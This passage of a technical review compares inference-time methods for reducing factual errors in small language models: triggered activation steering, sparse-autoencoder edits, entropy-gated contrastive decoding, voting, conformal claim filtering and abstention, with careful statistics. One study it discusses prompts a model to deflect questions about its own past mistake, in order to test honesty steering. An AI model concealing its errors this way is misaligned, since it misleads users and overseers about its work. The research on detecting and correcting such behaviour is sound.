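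The main experiments don't test mathematics or broad academic knowledge, and all the answers are a phrase or a sentence long. LITO may protect a model's other abilities by rejecting bad answers, but these results don't show that it does.

### Moving only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decided token by token whether to intervene. They studied honesty rather than factual accuracy. In their main test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and to instruct it to deflect when the user asks about it. The relevant fact is already in the prompt, so the model only has to disclose it.

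To prepare the method, they had the model write honest and dishonest answers to 50 such scenarios. They averaged the activations of one layer over each answer and fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as ITI's probes. This gives a direction $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$ between the two groups. For each token, the method calculates the projection $\rho = \langle h, \hat v \rangle$, which is the position of the activation $h$ along that direction. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, the method does nothing. If it is below, one of two edits follows:

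$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{(target)} \qquad\qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{(mirror)}$$

Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every selected token to the same position $s$, α standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects each selected token across the boundary when α is 1 and moves it further when α is larger.

The two versions treat borderline tokens very differently. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and honest answers have an average position of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With the strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty, 36 for the target version and 4 for the mirror version, three tokens would move as follows:

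| Position before | After target edit | After mirror edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 7 |

The target version pushes a token just below the boundary by 10.1, while the mirror version pushes it by only 0.8. A slightly misplaced boundary will therefore do much more damage with the target version.

This seems to have happened on Llama-3.3-70B. The table compares both versions with uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token. A judge model rated honesty from 0 to 100.

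| Model | Method | Honesty, all tokens steered | Honesty, only generated tokens steered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unsteered | 24 | 24 | – |
| | Uniform | 75 | 38 | about −13 |
| | Target | 77 | 42 | −16.4 |
| | Mirror | 62 | 42 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Unsteered | 31 | 31 | – |
| | Uniform | 80 | 45 | not stated |
| | Target | 66 | 47 | within 0.6 |
| | Mirror | 54 | 39 | within about 2.5 |

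On Llama, the target version lowered MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%, a larger loss than with no trigger. Herbster and colleagues found that neutral tokens, such as those in MMLU questions, fell near or below the boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest. The classifier was trained only on answers about the model's own mistakes, so it had no examples of where an exam question should fall. On Qwen, the loss almost disappeared, which supports their view that the boundary was the problem. A developer could check for this beforehand by running ordinary text through the model and counting the tokens that fall below the boundary.

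The mirror version did the least harm on Llama, but it also restored the least honesty, so some of its advantage may come from being a weaker intervention. A second experiment, in which the system prompt made the model respond coldly to distressed users, is better evidence for selective steering. On Llama, the mirror version raised compassion from 25 to 71 and left MMLU almost unchanged at 82.1%. Uniform steering raised compassion to 78 but lowered MMLU by about 7 points. Honest and dishonest activations overlapped more than compassionate and dismissive ones, which makes it harder to place a boundary for honesty.

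Herbster and colleagues tested no model near 8 billion parameters, and results from a 70B model may not apply to smaller ones. The target version's loss differed by about 16 points between the two models they tested. They also ran no dedicated arithmetic benchmark. Even the mirror version's loss of 3.3 points would exceed the 3-point limit that Raj used for CAA.

The paper's best evidence that the honesty direction works elsewhere comes from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The target version raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. But MASK is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and a model can be honest about a false belief.

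### Editing one token of the prompt or all of them

The choice of which tokens to steer can matter as much as the choice of direction. In the honesty experiment, steering only the generated tokens gave much weaker results than steering both the prompt and the generated tokens. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. An ordinary factual question contains no such instruction, so steering the prompt may not have the same advantage there.

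Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested models close to the size considered here and edited only the last token of the prompt. Their method makes the same edit to every prompt, regardless of the question.

They build the edit from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set (about 131,000 in these experiments). Each direction is called a feature and is meant to stand for one recognisable thing, which a single activation rarely does. Steering adds the chosen features to the residual stream, as CAA does with its vector.

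Zhang and colleagues used existing SAEs for the three models instead of training their own, but they still needed labelled examples in which the model had followed or ignored a document that contradicted its memory. An earlier method, SPARE, steers a large group of features whose activity is statistically related to following the document. Zhang and colleagues suspected that many of these features are redundant, so they developed Key Path Identification (KPI) to select a smaller set. They strengthened the leading candidates one at a time, recorded which other features became more active, and favoured features that many others activated. They then tested these features individually and kept 8 to 15 per setting, spread over several layers.

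The target is context-faithfulness, and every test question is one where the model had kept to its original answer despite a document with a substituted one. As in the earlier tests on NQ-Swap, a higher score means more false names. The table shows results for features chosen on NQ-Swap, in percent:

| Model | Method | Follows the document | MMLU, last token edited | MMLU, all tokens edited | GSM8K, last token edited |
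|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | 0.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 38.2 |
| | SPARE | 68.8 | 64.1 | 24.2 | 32.0 |
| | KPI | 72.8 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 0.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 40.9 |
| | SPARE | 48.8 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
| | KPI | 50.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 0.7 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| | SPARE | 69.5 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 55.4 |
| | KPI | 79.3 | 69.6 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

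Editing only the last token left MMLU scores almost unchanged with both methods. When SPARE edited every token, MMLU scores fell to about chance, and the models began to write fragments of web addresses. Scores fell much less with KPI, although Gemma lost 9 points.

This comparison exaggerates the danger of editing all tokens. Zhang and colleagues tuned the strengths for editing one position and then appear to have used the same strengths at every position, which is a far larger intervention. Someone who planned to edit every token would choose a lower strength. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the models followed the document when every token was edited, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would remain at a lower strength.

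The GSM8K results are less reassuring than the MMLU scores. With KPI, Llama 3 8B lost 5.2 points on GSM8K, about 69 problems, although its MMLU score didn't fall. The other two models lost 2.1 and 1.1 points, small enough differences that chance could explain them. Although KPI makes only a single edit, that edit can affect a long solution because every later token can attend to the edited position.

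KPI preserves good answers better than SPARE. On questions where the models had already followed a document that didn't conflict with their memory, KPI kept 95% to 99% of the answers faithful, compared with 77% to 95% for SPARE. Zhang and colleagues didn't test documents that don't answer the question, the kind that caused the worst failures in Goyal and Daumé's steering experiments.

### Intervening when the next token is uncertain

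*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI), which intervenes only when the model is uncertain. At each step, MTI measures the entropy of the next-token prediction and intervenes if the entropy is above a threshold τ. The threshold has to be chosen, but MTI works without a fitted classifier or steering vector.

The edit contrasts two predictions. One uses the text as it stands, $c$, and the other uses the same text with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added, $\bar c$:

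$$\log \hat p(x) = \omega \log p(x \mid c) + (1-\omega)\log p(x \mid \bar c)$$

With ω = 1.5, this gives the same weights as context-aware decoding with α = 0.5, but the reference prediction comes from a prompt that suggests the output is wrong. The two predictions share almost all their text, so the model can reuse its earlier computation and needs little more.

If only two tokens are possible, an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). The prediction in the first section, where "Seattle" was 1.65 times as probable as "Olympia", would have an entropy of about 0.66, so MTI would intervene on it with a threshold of 0.5 but not 1.0.

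The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the two smallest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-8B, which both write out long solutions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns give scores on mathematics tests.

| Model | Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Plain | 44.5 | 29.3 | 84.6 | 54.2 |
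| | Contrast at every token | 47.8 | 32.3 | 92.4 | 48.3 |
| | MTI, τ = 0.5 | 54.3 | 51.5 | 93.6 | 51.7 |
| | MTI, τ = 1.0 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 91.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 70.5 | 57.1 | 96.8 | 73.8 |
| | Contrast at every token | 70.2 | 57.6 | 92.6 | 73.3 |
| | MTI, τ = 0.5 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 77.1 |
| | MTI, τ = 1.0 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 75.4 |

At τ = 1.0, MTI intervened on about 13% of DeepSeek's tokens and 10% of Qwen's in the tests other than AIME. In most cases it did better than contrasting at every token, which supports the idea that a trigger can protect a sound chain of reasoning.

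DeepSeek's 22-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is misleading. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding and report that the plain model often repeated itself, so almost anything that breaks a loop would help it. Replacing "OUTPUT ERROR" with irrelevant prompts such as "apple" also improved DeepSeek's average score, although by less. The Qwen results are more informative, and the gains there are small. Qwen's 3.5-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to seven questions.

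Intervening at confident steps may be harmful in itself, as Yang and colleagues argue, but their experiment is too small to establish it. On AIME, Qwen scored 71.7% when the contrast acted only at tokens with an entropy of 1.5 or less, and 78.3% when it acted only at tokens above that. The test has 30 problems, each run eight times, so these scores amount to 5 fewer and 11 more correct answers out of 240 than the plain model's. Repeated runs of the same problem also aren't independent.

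Their argument for using entropy has a similar gap. They show that wrong answers on AIME have more total entropy than right ones, but the total grows with every token, so a longer answer will score higher even if its entropy per token is no higher. Models probably write longer answers to problems they have trouble solving.

One printed example also raises doubts about what the intervention corrects. When asked to add up the digits of a decimal, Qwen made an arithmetic mistake with a threshold of 2.5 and got the right answer with a threshold of 2.0. The extra interventions near the start of the successful solution changed "structure" to "De", which became "Denominator", and added "combining". Neither change fixed a wrong calculation, but they seem to have led the model to write a different solution, which happened to be correct.

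MTI has not been shown to reduce factual errors. Yang and colleagues say it is meant to improve reasoning rather than control hallucination, and they ran none of the usual factuality tests. Their closest test to one of factuality is MMLU-Pro, where Qwen gained 1.4 to 1.8 points. This is encouraging because the test has about 12,000 questions, but many of them need calculation, so the gain could come entirely from better reasoning.

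### Confident errors and misplaced boundaries

An entropy trigger misses errors to which the model assigns a high probability. If the wrong answer "Seattle" has a probability of 95% and "Olympia" has the other 5%, the entropy is only 0.20, and MTI would not intervene at either threshold in the table. This could be common with the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA. Entropy also rises when several phrasings would work equally well, so the trigger will sometimes intervene on a choice of wording that doesn't affect the facts.

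Confidence may be an even worse guide in very small models. On SciQ, the 0.6 confidence threshold that helped the 7B models on some datasets lowered GPT-2 Large's TA score from 39.4% to 27.8%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suspect that smaller models' confidence matches their accuracy poorly. With LITO's trained classifier, GPT-2 Large scored 47.0% on the same dataset.

A trained trigger can catch some confident errors because it can use the model's internal activations, not just its final probabilities. It is less reliable on text unlike its training examples, as happened on MMLU, where the honesty boundary was misplaced. LITO had a milder version of this problem. Its classifier transferred poorly to other datasets when trained on TruthfulQA, but when trained on TriviaQA, which covers a much wider range of topics, it did nearly as well as classifiers trained specifically for each dataset.

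A trigger is most likely to help when the intervention often spoils right answers and the model's original wrong answers share a detectable feature. If the intervention rarely does harm, the trigger has little to prevent, and the errors it misses go uncorrected. When the trigger is unreliable, a correction that shrinks near the boundary, as in the mirror version, reduces the damage from false alarms.

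Before using a trigger, a developer should measure how often it selects wrong answers, right answers, and unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. None of these four studies reports all three rates for a factual intervention on a small model. LITO would be a good method to test first, because adding a strength of zero to its five options would let it skip steering. Running that version on GSM8K would show whether the classifier can identify questions that need no steering.

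## Sampling again, removing claims and declining to answer

A system can also work with finished answers, without changing the model's internal computation. It can generate several answers and take a vote, delete doubtful claims, or decline to answer. This avoids the disturbance that a steering vector can cause at each step of a calculation. The drawbacks are extra computation and lost content, and the loss is easy to miss because a system that answers fewer questions can look more accurate.

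### Counting errors when a system declines

Huang separates three quantities. With $A$ for the event that the system answers and $E$ for an error,

$$C = \Pr(A), \qquad R_{\text{sel}} = \Pr(E \mid A), \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = \Pr(E \cap A) = C\,R_{\text{sel}}$$

$C$ is coverage, $R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among answered questions, and $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the error rate per question asked.

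Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A more cautious system declines 40 of the 100 questions, including 30 that the model got wrong. The last column shows the average result of declining 40 at random.

| | Answers everything | Declines 40, of which 30 wrong | Declines 40 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers | 60 | 50 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 24 |
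| Error among answers | 40% | 16.7% | 40% |
| Error per question asked | 40% | 10% | 24% |

Declining 40% of questions at random lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly from 40% to 24%, although the remaining answers are no more reliable. The share of given answers that are wrong stays at 40%, but a system could bring this second measure to zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

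The cautious system gives 10 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. This is better for the user if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. LITO's option to decline involves the same tradeoff, and TruthfulQA's informativeness score is one attempt to measure the loss from refusals.

### Voting among several answers

In self-consistency, the model answers the same question $N$ times, usually writing out its reasoning, and the system returns the most common final answer:

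$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if attempt $i$ ended in answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The attempts have to use random sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same text every time.

Voting works when wrong answers are spread out enough that the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and the rest are split evenly among twenty wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 3.5% of the votes, and the right one wins almost every time if there are enough attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result for PaLM 540B, a large Google model, whose GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples.

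Now suppose that 40% of the attempts make the same slip and reach the same wrong total, while only 30% reach the right one. The wrong total will almost always win a large vote, so voting does worse than a single attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which is true only of questions where the right answer is also the model's most likely one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a related limit for the case where each vote is either right or wrong. Applied to repeated sampling, it means that the error rate of a large vote approaches the share of questions on which a single attempt is right less than half the time.

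Small models probably meet more questions of that kind. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from the developers of MTI, tested voting over five samples on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They object to taking a fixed number of samples from work on large models and using it for every question, regardless of difficulty. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) claims that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Average accuracy could still rise if voting adds more correct answers on easier problems than it removes on hard ones.

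### A comparison with self-reflection

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), a preprint from March, compares voting with two other methods. In self-reflection, the model writes a solution, criticises it in response to a second prompt and then revises it. In dual-model reasoning, two models solve the problem separately and the system accepts the answer only if they agree. The questions come from Open-Platypus, a public collection that covers science, mathematics and coding. The table gives the share of answers accepted, in percent:

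| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among six samples | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| Self-reflection | 47.2 | 50.6 |
| Agreement between two models | 48.7 | 47.4 |

The abstract puts the gain from repeated sampling at 9 to 15 percentage points, but the detailed results show only 8.7. Self-reflection gained 3.4.

This is weak evidence about small open models, because the preprint never names the model it tested. It refers to "LLM" and cites *Mortgage Language Model* (2025), which describes a model adapted to mortgage finance. But the introduction uses the same citation for language models in general, so this may not be the model tested. The preprint also doesn't report the number of questions or any confidence intervals. One language model picks the majority answer and another marks it, apparently without a human check. The three starting scores differ by up to 9 points, about as much as voting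 gained, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. Voting probably did help, as it had in earlier work, but there is little reason to expect a particular 3B or 8B model to gain the same amount.

The 47.4% reported for dual-model reasoning seems to be the share of questions on which the two models agreed, which is coverage, not accuracy. A user would need the error rate among the answers accepted because the models agreed, and the preprint doesn't report it. The preprint treats the closeness of 47.4% to the 48.7% of answers that were right as a sign that agreement can stand in for correctness. But the two percentages could cover different questions, and it is arithmetically possible that none of the accepted answers was right.

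The small gain from self-reflection is less surprising. As Huang points out, the second attempt relies on the same stored knowledge as the first, and earlier tests on reasoning tasks found that a model revising without outside feedback can keep its errors or add new ones. The net gain of 3.4 points could therefore be the result of many corrections and nearly as many new errors.

Retrieved evidence gives the second attempt new information, but the revision can still lose content. Huang compares two editors, EFEC and RARR, that revised the same drafts using the same evidence. On Natural Questions, EFEC raised the source-support score by 12.9 points, but only 16% of its revisions fully preserved the draft's intended meaning. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intended meaning in 90% of cases.

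### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among samples is also a popular way to decide when to decline. If a model is asked for the capital of Washington State and names a different city each time, its answers are probably unreliable. But if it learned the wrong answer in training, it may say "Seattle" every time, and the agreement will make the error seem reliable.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, a different group from the one that studied the reliability of steering vectors, call this a self-consistent error. They drew 15 samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They then measured how well several detectors could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing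 gives 0.5. These are the results on SciQ:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated errors | Llama 3.1 8B, varying errors | Qwen2.5 7B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5 7B, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
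| Probes on two models' activations | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. It was among the best detectors of errors that changed from sample to sample, but no better than guessing on errors the model repeated. This follows almost from the definition, because repeated answers don't vary in meaning. The other detectors don't rely on this variation, yet they also did worse on repeated errors, which suggests that these errors are also harder to distinguish from knowledge inside the model.

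Sampling again should expose a larger share of a small model's errors than a large model's. In Llama models from 1B to 70B and Qwen models from 3B to 72B, Tan and colleagues counted the errors that varied between samples and those that repeated. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more. Repeated errors, which sampling again tends to miss, therefore make up a smaller share of a small model's mistakes.

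A second model can help detect some of the remaining errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. The method in the last row of the table therefore adds a probe on a second model's activations as that model reads the answer. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a second model as small as Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879.

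Different models don't always err independently, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 87% is compatible with the earlier 9.6% because every model sees the same tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice test, while the 9.6% includes only cases where both models repeated the same error in their own words.

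### Removing claims below a calibrated threshold

Voting suits questions with one short answer. A biography may contain twenty claims, most of them true, and declining to give any of it would waste the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. It works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions and have the model answer them. Split each answer into separate claims and label every claim true or false.
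2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α (unrelated to steering strength), sort the $n$ thresholds from low to high, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, remove the claims that don't clear this threshold, and merge the others into a text.

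Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration answers score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the system removes every claim that scores 0.70 or less. A new answer claims that Anna Berg ran a museum (0.95), studied in Vienna (0.65) and won a national prize (0.40). If only the prize is invented, the system removes that false claim but also the true one about Vienna.

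The guarantee rests on a simple argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine, the threshold it would need is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine calibration thresholds is therefore 80%. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds on average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the system could be right 95% of the time about famous people and much less often about obscure ones. It also depends on whoever labelled the claims. It doesn't cover completeness, so an empty answer satisfies it by containing no false claims. Random confidence scores would satisfy it too, but the system would have to remove far more text. A better scorer lets the system keep more true claims under the same guarantee.

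Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and the filter kept about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, the share rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and some award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. A filter like this can delete a wrong step from a mathematical solution but can't replace it with the correct step.

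### What the filter leaves on smaller models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on open models, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 models from 0.6B upwards. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system gives the model documents along with the question. In their tests, every prompt contained a reference text sufficient to answer the question, but a real search system may not retrieve one.

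At strict targets, all the scoring methods Chen and colleagues compared kept only a limited share of the true claims, and the filter often left too little to be useful. The usual measure of factuality does not show this, because it counts an empty answer as correct. They therefore also report how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

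They argue that filtering mostly preserves useful content, because the share of useful answers is higher when counting only questions whose unfiltered answer was useful. But their formula divides the same number of useful filtered answers by a smaller number of questions, so the share can't fall, however much the filter removes. This comparison is therefore not evidence that filtering preserves useful content.

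For small models, the reference text may matter more than the filter. The text improved the answers of all three Llama models, and Qwen3 4B with the text did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of little-known people.

The guarantee failed when the calibration data did not match the test data. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using the 2024 GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers written by smaller models. With Qwen3 4B, factuality fell below the target, especially on mathematics and at strict targets. Scorers based on entailment, which check whether the reference text supports a claim, seemed more robust, but they removed much of the true content and also missed the target with Llama 3.2 3B. A developer who switches to another model therefore has to calibrate again, even if the questions stay the same.

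Part of this failure could come from the labels. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, but GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, labelled the new ones. In a check on 200 claims, it agreed with each of two students about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but a 95% guarantee based on its labels may not hold when a person labels the claims.

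In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply, and on mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored factuality to the target level but left many more answers empty. The false claims were deliberately convincing, so this test is harsher than ordinary use. It also shows that the method can meet its factuality target with a poor scorer by removing nearly every claim.

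Small models can score claims, at least when there is a good reference text. When GPT-5 nano wrote the biographies, larger Llama models scored claims better than smaller ones, but Qwen3 0.6B did as well as much larger Qwen models, and size made no consistent difference among SmolLM2 models. A DeBERTa entailment model with only 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models on biographies. Chen and colleagues report that it used over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, although their own figures for 2,000 tokens give a factor of about 29. The larger number may include the repeated scoring runs that they averaged.

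The entailment models kept fewer true claims on mathematics, probably because a reference text doesn't contain the steps of a new calculation. They would also keep a false claim that repeats a mistake in the reference text.

### Declining during decoding

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, build the option to decline into decoding itself, so their method does change token scores. Contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA) mixes the logits from three prompts: the question alone ($z^p$), the question with a document ($z^c$), and a version that tells the model to decline if it doesn't know ($z^a$):

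$$z = w^p z^p + w^c z^c + (1 - w^p - w^c)\, z^a$$

The weights depend on how much more certain the model is with the real question or document than with meaningless placeholders. If neither makes it more certain, the prompt to decline gets most of the weight. The printed formula subtracts the uncertainties in the opposite order, probably by mistake. CDA needs no training but roughly doubles the computation needed for decoding.

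The test questions were designed so that in a quarter of cases neither the model's memory nor the document contained the answer. Kim and colleagues use "coverage" for right answers plus refusals, so their figures need converting before anyone compares them with the definitions above. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, the conversion gives these results, in percent:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error among answers |
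|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0.3 | 49.9 |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 38.4 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 62.4 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 37.5 |
| CDA | 52.3 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 38.3 |

Telling the model to decline made results worse, because the model then declined many questions it could have answered. CDA did much better. Adaptive contrastive decoding weighs memory against the document in a similar way but almost never declines. Compared with that method, CDA answered 10 points fewer questions correctly and only 5 points fewer incorrectly, and the answers it did give were no more reliable.

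The trade-off was better on the other two datasets. CDA lowered the share of answers that were wrong from 34.9% to 30.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and from 32.7% to 28.0% on TriviaQA. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell by about 9 percentage points and right answers by about 7 on both datasets. Kim and colleagues tested only short answers, so it is unclear whether CDA would interrupt a long calculation by declining to answer partway through.

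## How to tell a real trade-off from a measurement error

Most of the studies above compare average scores with and without the intervention. A difference between the two can look like a trade-off when it is only chance. A test can also miss a real trade-off if it is too small, or too hard for the model to show a loss. Keeping the result for each question, instead of only the total, avoids much of this problem.

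### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions twice, first unmodified and then with an intervention:

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 190 | 250 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, but 100 answers have changed, not 20. Huang proposes separating the two kinds of change. If $n_{01}$ is the number of answers that go from wrong to right, $n_{10}$ the number that go from right to wrong, and $N$ the number of questions, then

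$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{N}$$

In the example, the repair rate is 60/250 (24%), the harm rate is 40/250 (16%), and the net gain Δ is 4 points.

The two rates help predict what might happen to a better model. If $a$ is the share of questions the model already gets right, $r$ the repair rate and $h$ the harm rate, the net change in accuracy is $r(1-a) - ha$. With a repair rate of 24% and a harm rate of 16%, accuracy rises 4 points from a starting accuracy of 50%, stays the same at 60%, and falls 8 points at 80%. The rates would differ between models, but a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. The same arithmetic applies to unrelated tasks. An intervention that changes a tenth of a model's answers roughly at random lowers accuracy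 only a little on tasks where the model was near chance, but a lot on tasks where it was nearly always right.

Paired results also give a more precise estimate. The standard error of the change is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{n_{01}+n_{10}}{N} - \Delta^2\right)}$$

which comes to 1.99 points here. The 95% interval is Δ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the data only just rule out no gain at all. Someone who had only the two averages would have to treat them as separate samples, and the interval would widen to about −2.2 to 10.2.

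Huang also suggests reporting which right answers became wrong, because the average could rise while accuracy on one kind of knowledge falls. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter should also run the unmodified model twice to see how many answers change without the intervention.

### What 64 problems can hide

Suppose a steering vector spoils 9 of 64 arithmetic answers and repairs 3. Accuracy falls by 9.4 points, which would be a serious loss, but the 95% interval runs from about −19.7 to +1.0. Because the interval includes zero, the loss is not statistically significant. With one more answer spoiled and one fewer repaired, the interval would run from −22.7 to −2.3, and the loss would be significant.

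The next table shows the approximate half-width of the interval and the chance of detecting a true loss for each test size, assuming that an intervention changes a fifth of the answers, as in the 500-question example.

| Questions | Half-width of interval (points) | Chance of detecting a 3-point loss | Chance of detecting a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.0 | 8% | 45% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 32% | over 99% |
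| 1,319 (GSM8K's full test set) | 2.4 | 68% | over 99% |

A 64-problem test would miss a real 10-point loss more than half the time, and even a 500-question test would miss a 3-point loss about two times in three.

In Raj's GSM8K result, 14 of the 56 conditions had an interval entirely below zero. That is many more than the one or two we would expect by chance if steering had no effect in any condition.

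The average loss of 10 points is still less certain than 56 conditions might suggest, because all of them used the same 64 problems. The 14 conditions on each model are also compared with the same unmodified run. If the model got three borderline problems right by luck in that run, almost any change could make it get them wrong, and the measured loss in all 14 conditions would be up to 4.7 points too large.

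Chance variation in the unmodified runs is a less plausible explanation for the association between stronger steering and larger losses. The association appeared within every model, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.53. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation (0.82 versus 0.49), perhaps because a few of the strongest settings caused very large losses.

### "No significant change" and "preserved"

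A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no change. Saying that an ability was preserved is a stronger claim, because it means that any loss is too small to matter. Suppose steering changes 5 of 64 answers from right to wrong and 5 others from wrong to right. The measured change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.7 to +9.7 percentage points, so the true loss could be nearly 10 points.

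To establish preservation, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and then show that the whole interval lies above that limit. With a margin of 3 points, five possible results would lead to these conclusions:

| 95% interval for the change (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.4 to +2.4 | Preserved within the margin |
| −2.6 to −0.4 | A real loss, but within the margin |
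| −8.8 to −1.6 | A real loss, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| −12.0 to −5.0 | A loss larger than the margin |
| −19.7 to +1.0 | Unresolved |

With Key Path Identification, Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score fell by 5.2 points. If the two scores are treated as independent samples of 1,319 problems each, the interval for that drop is roughly the middle one. The paired results, which compare the two runs problem by problem, might show whether the loss exceeds 3 points.

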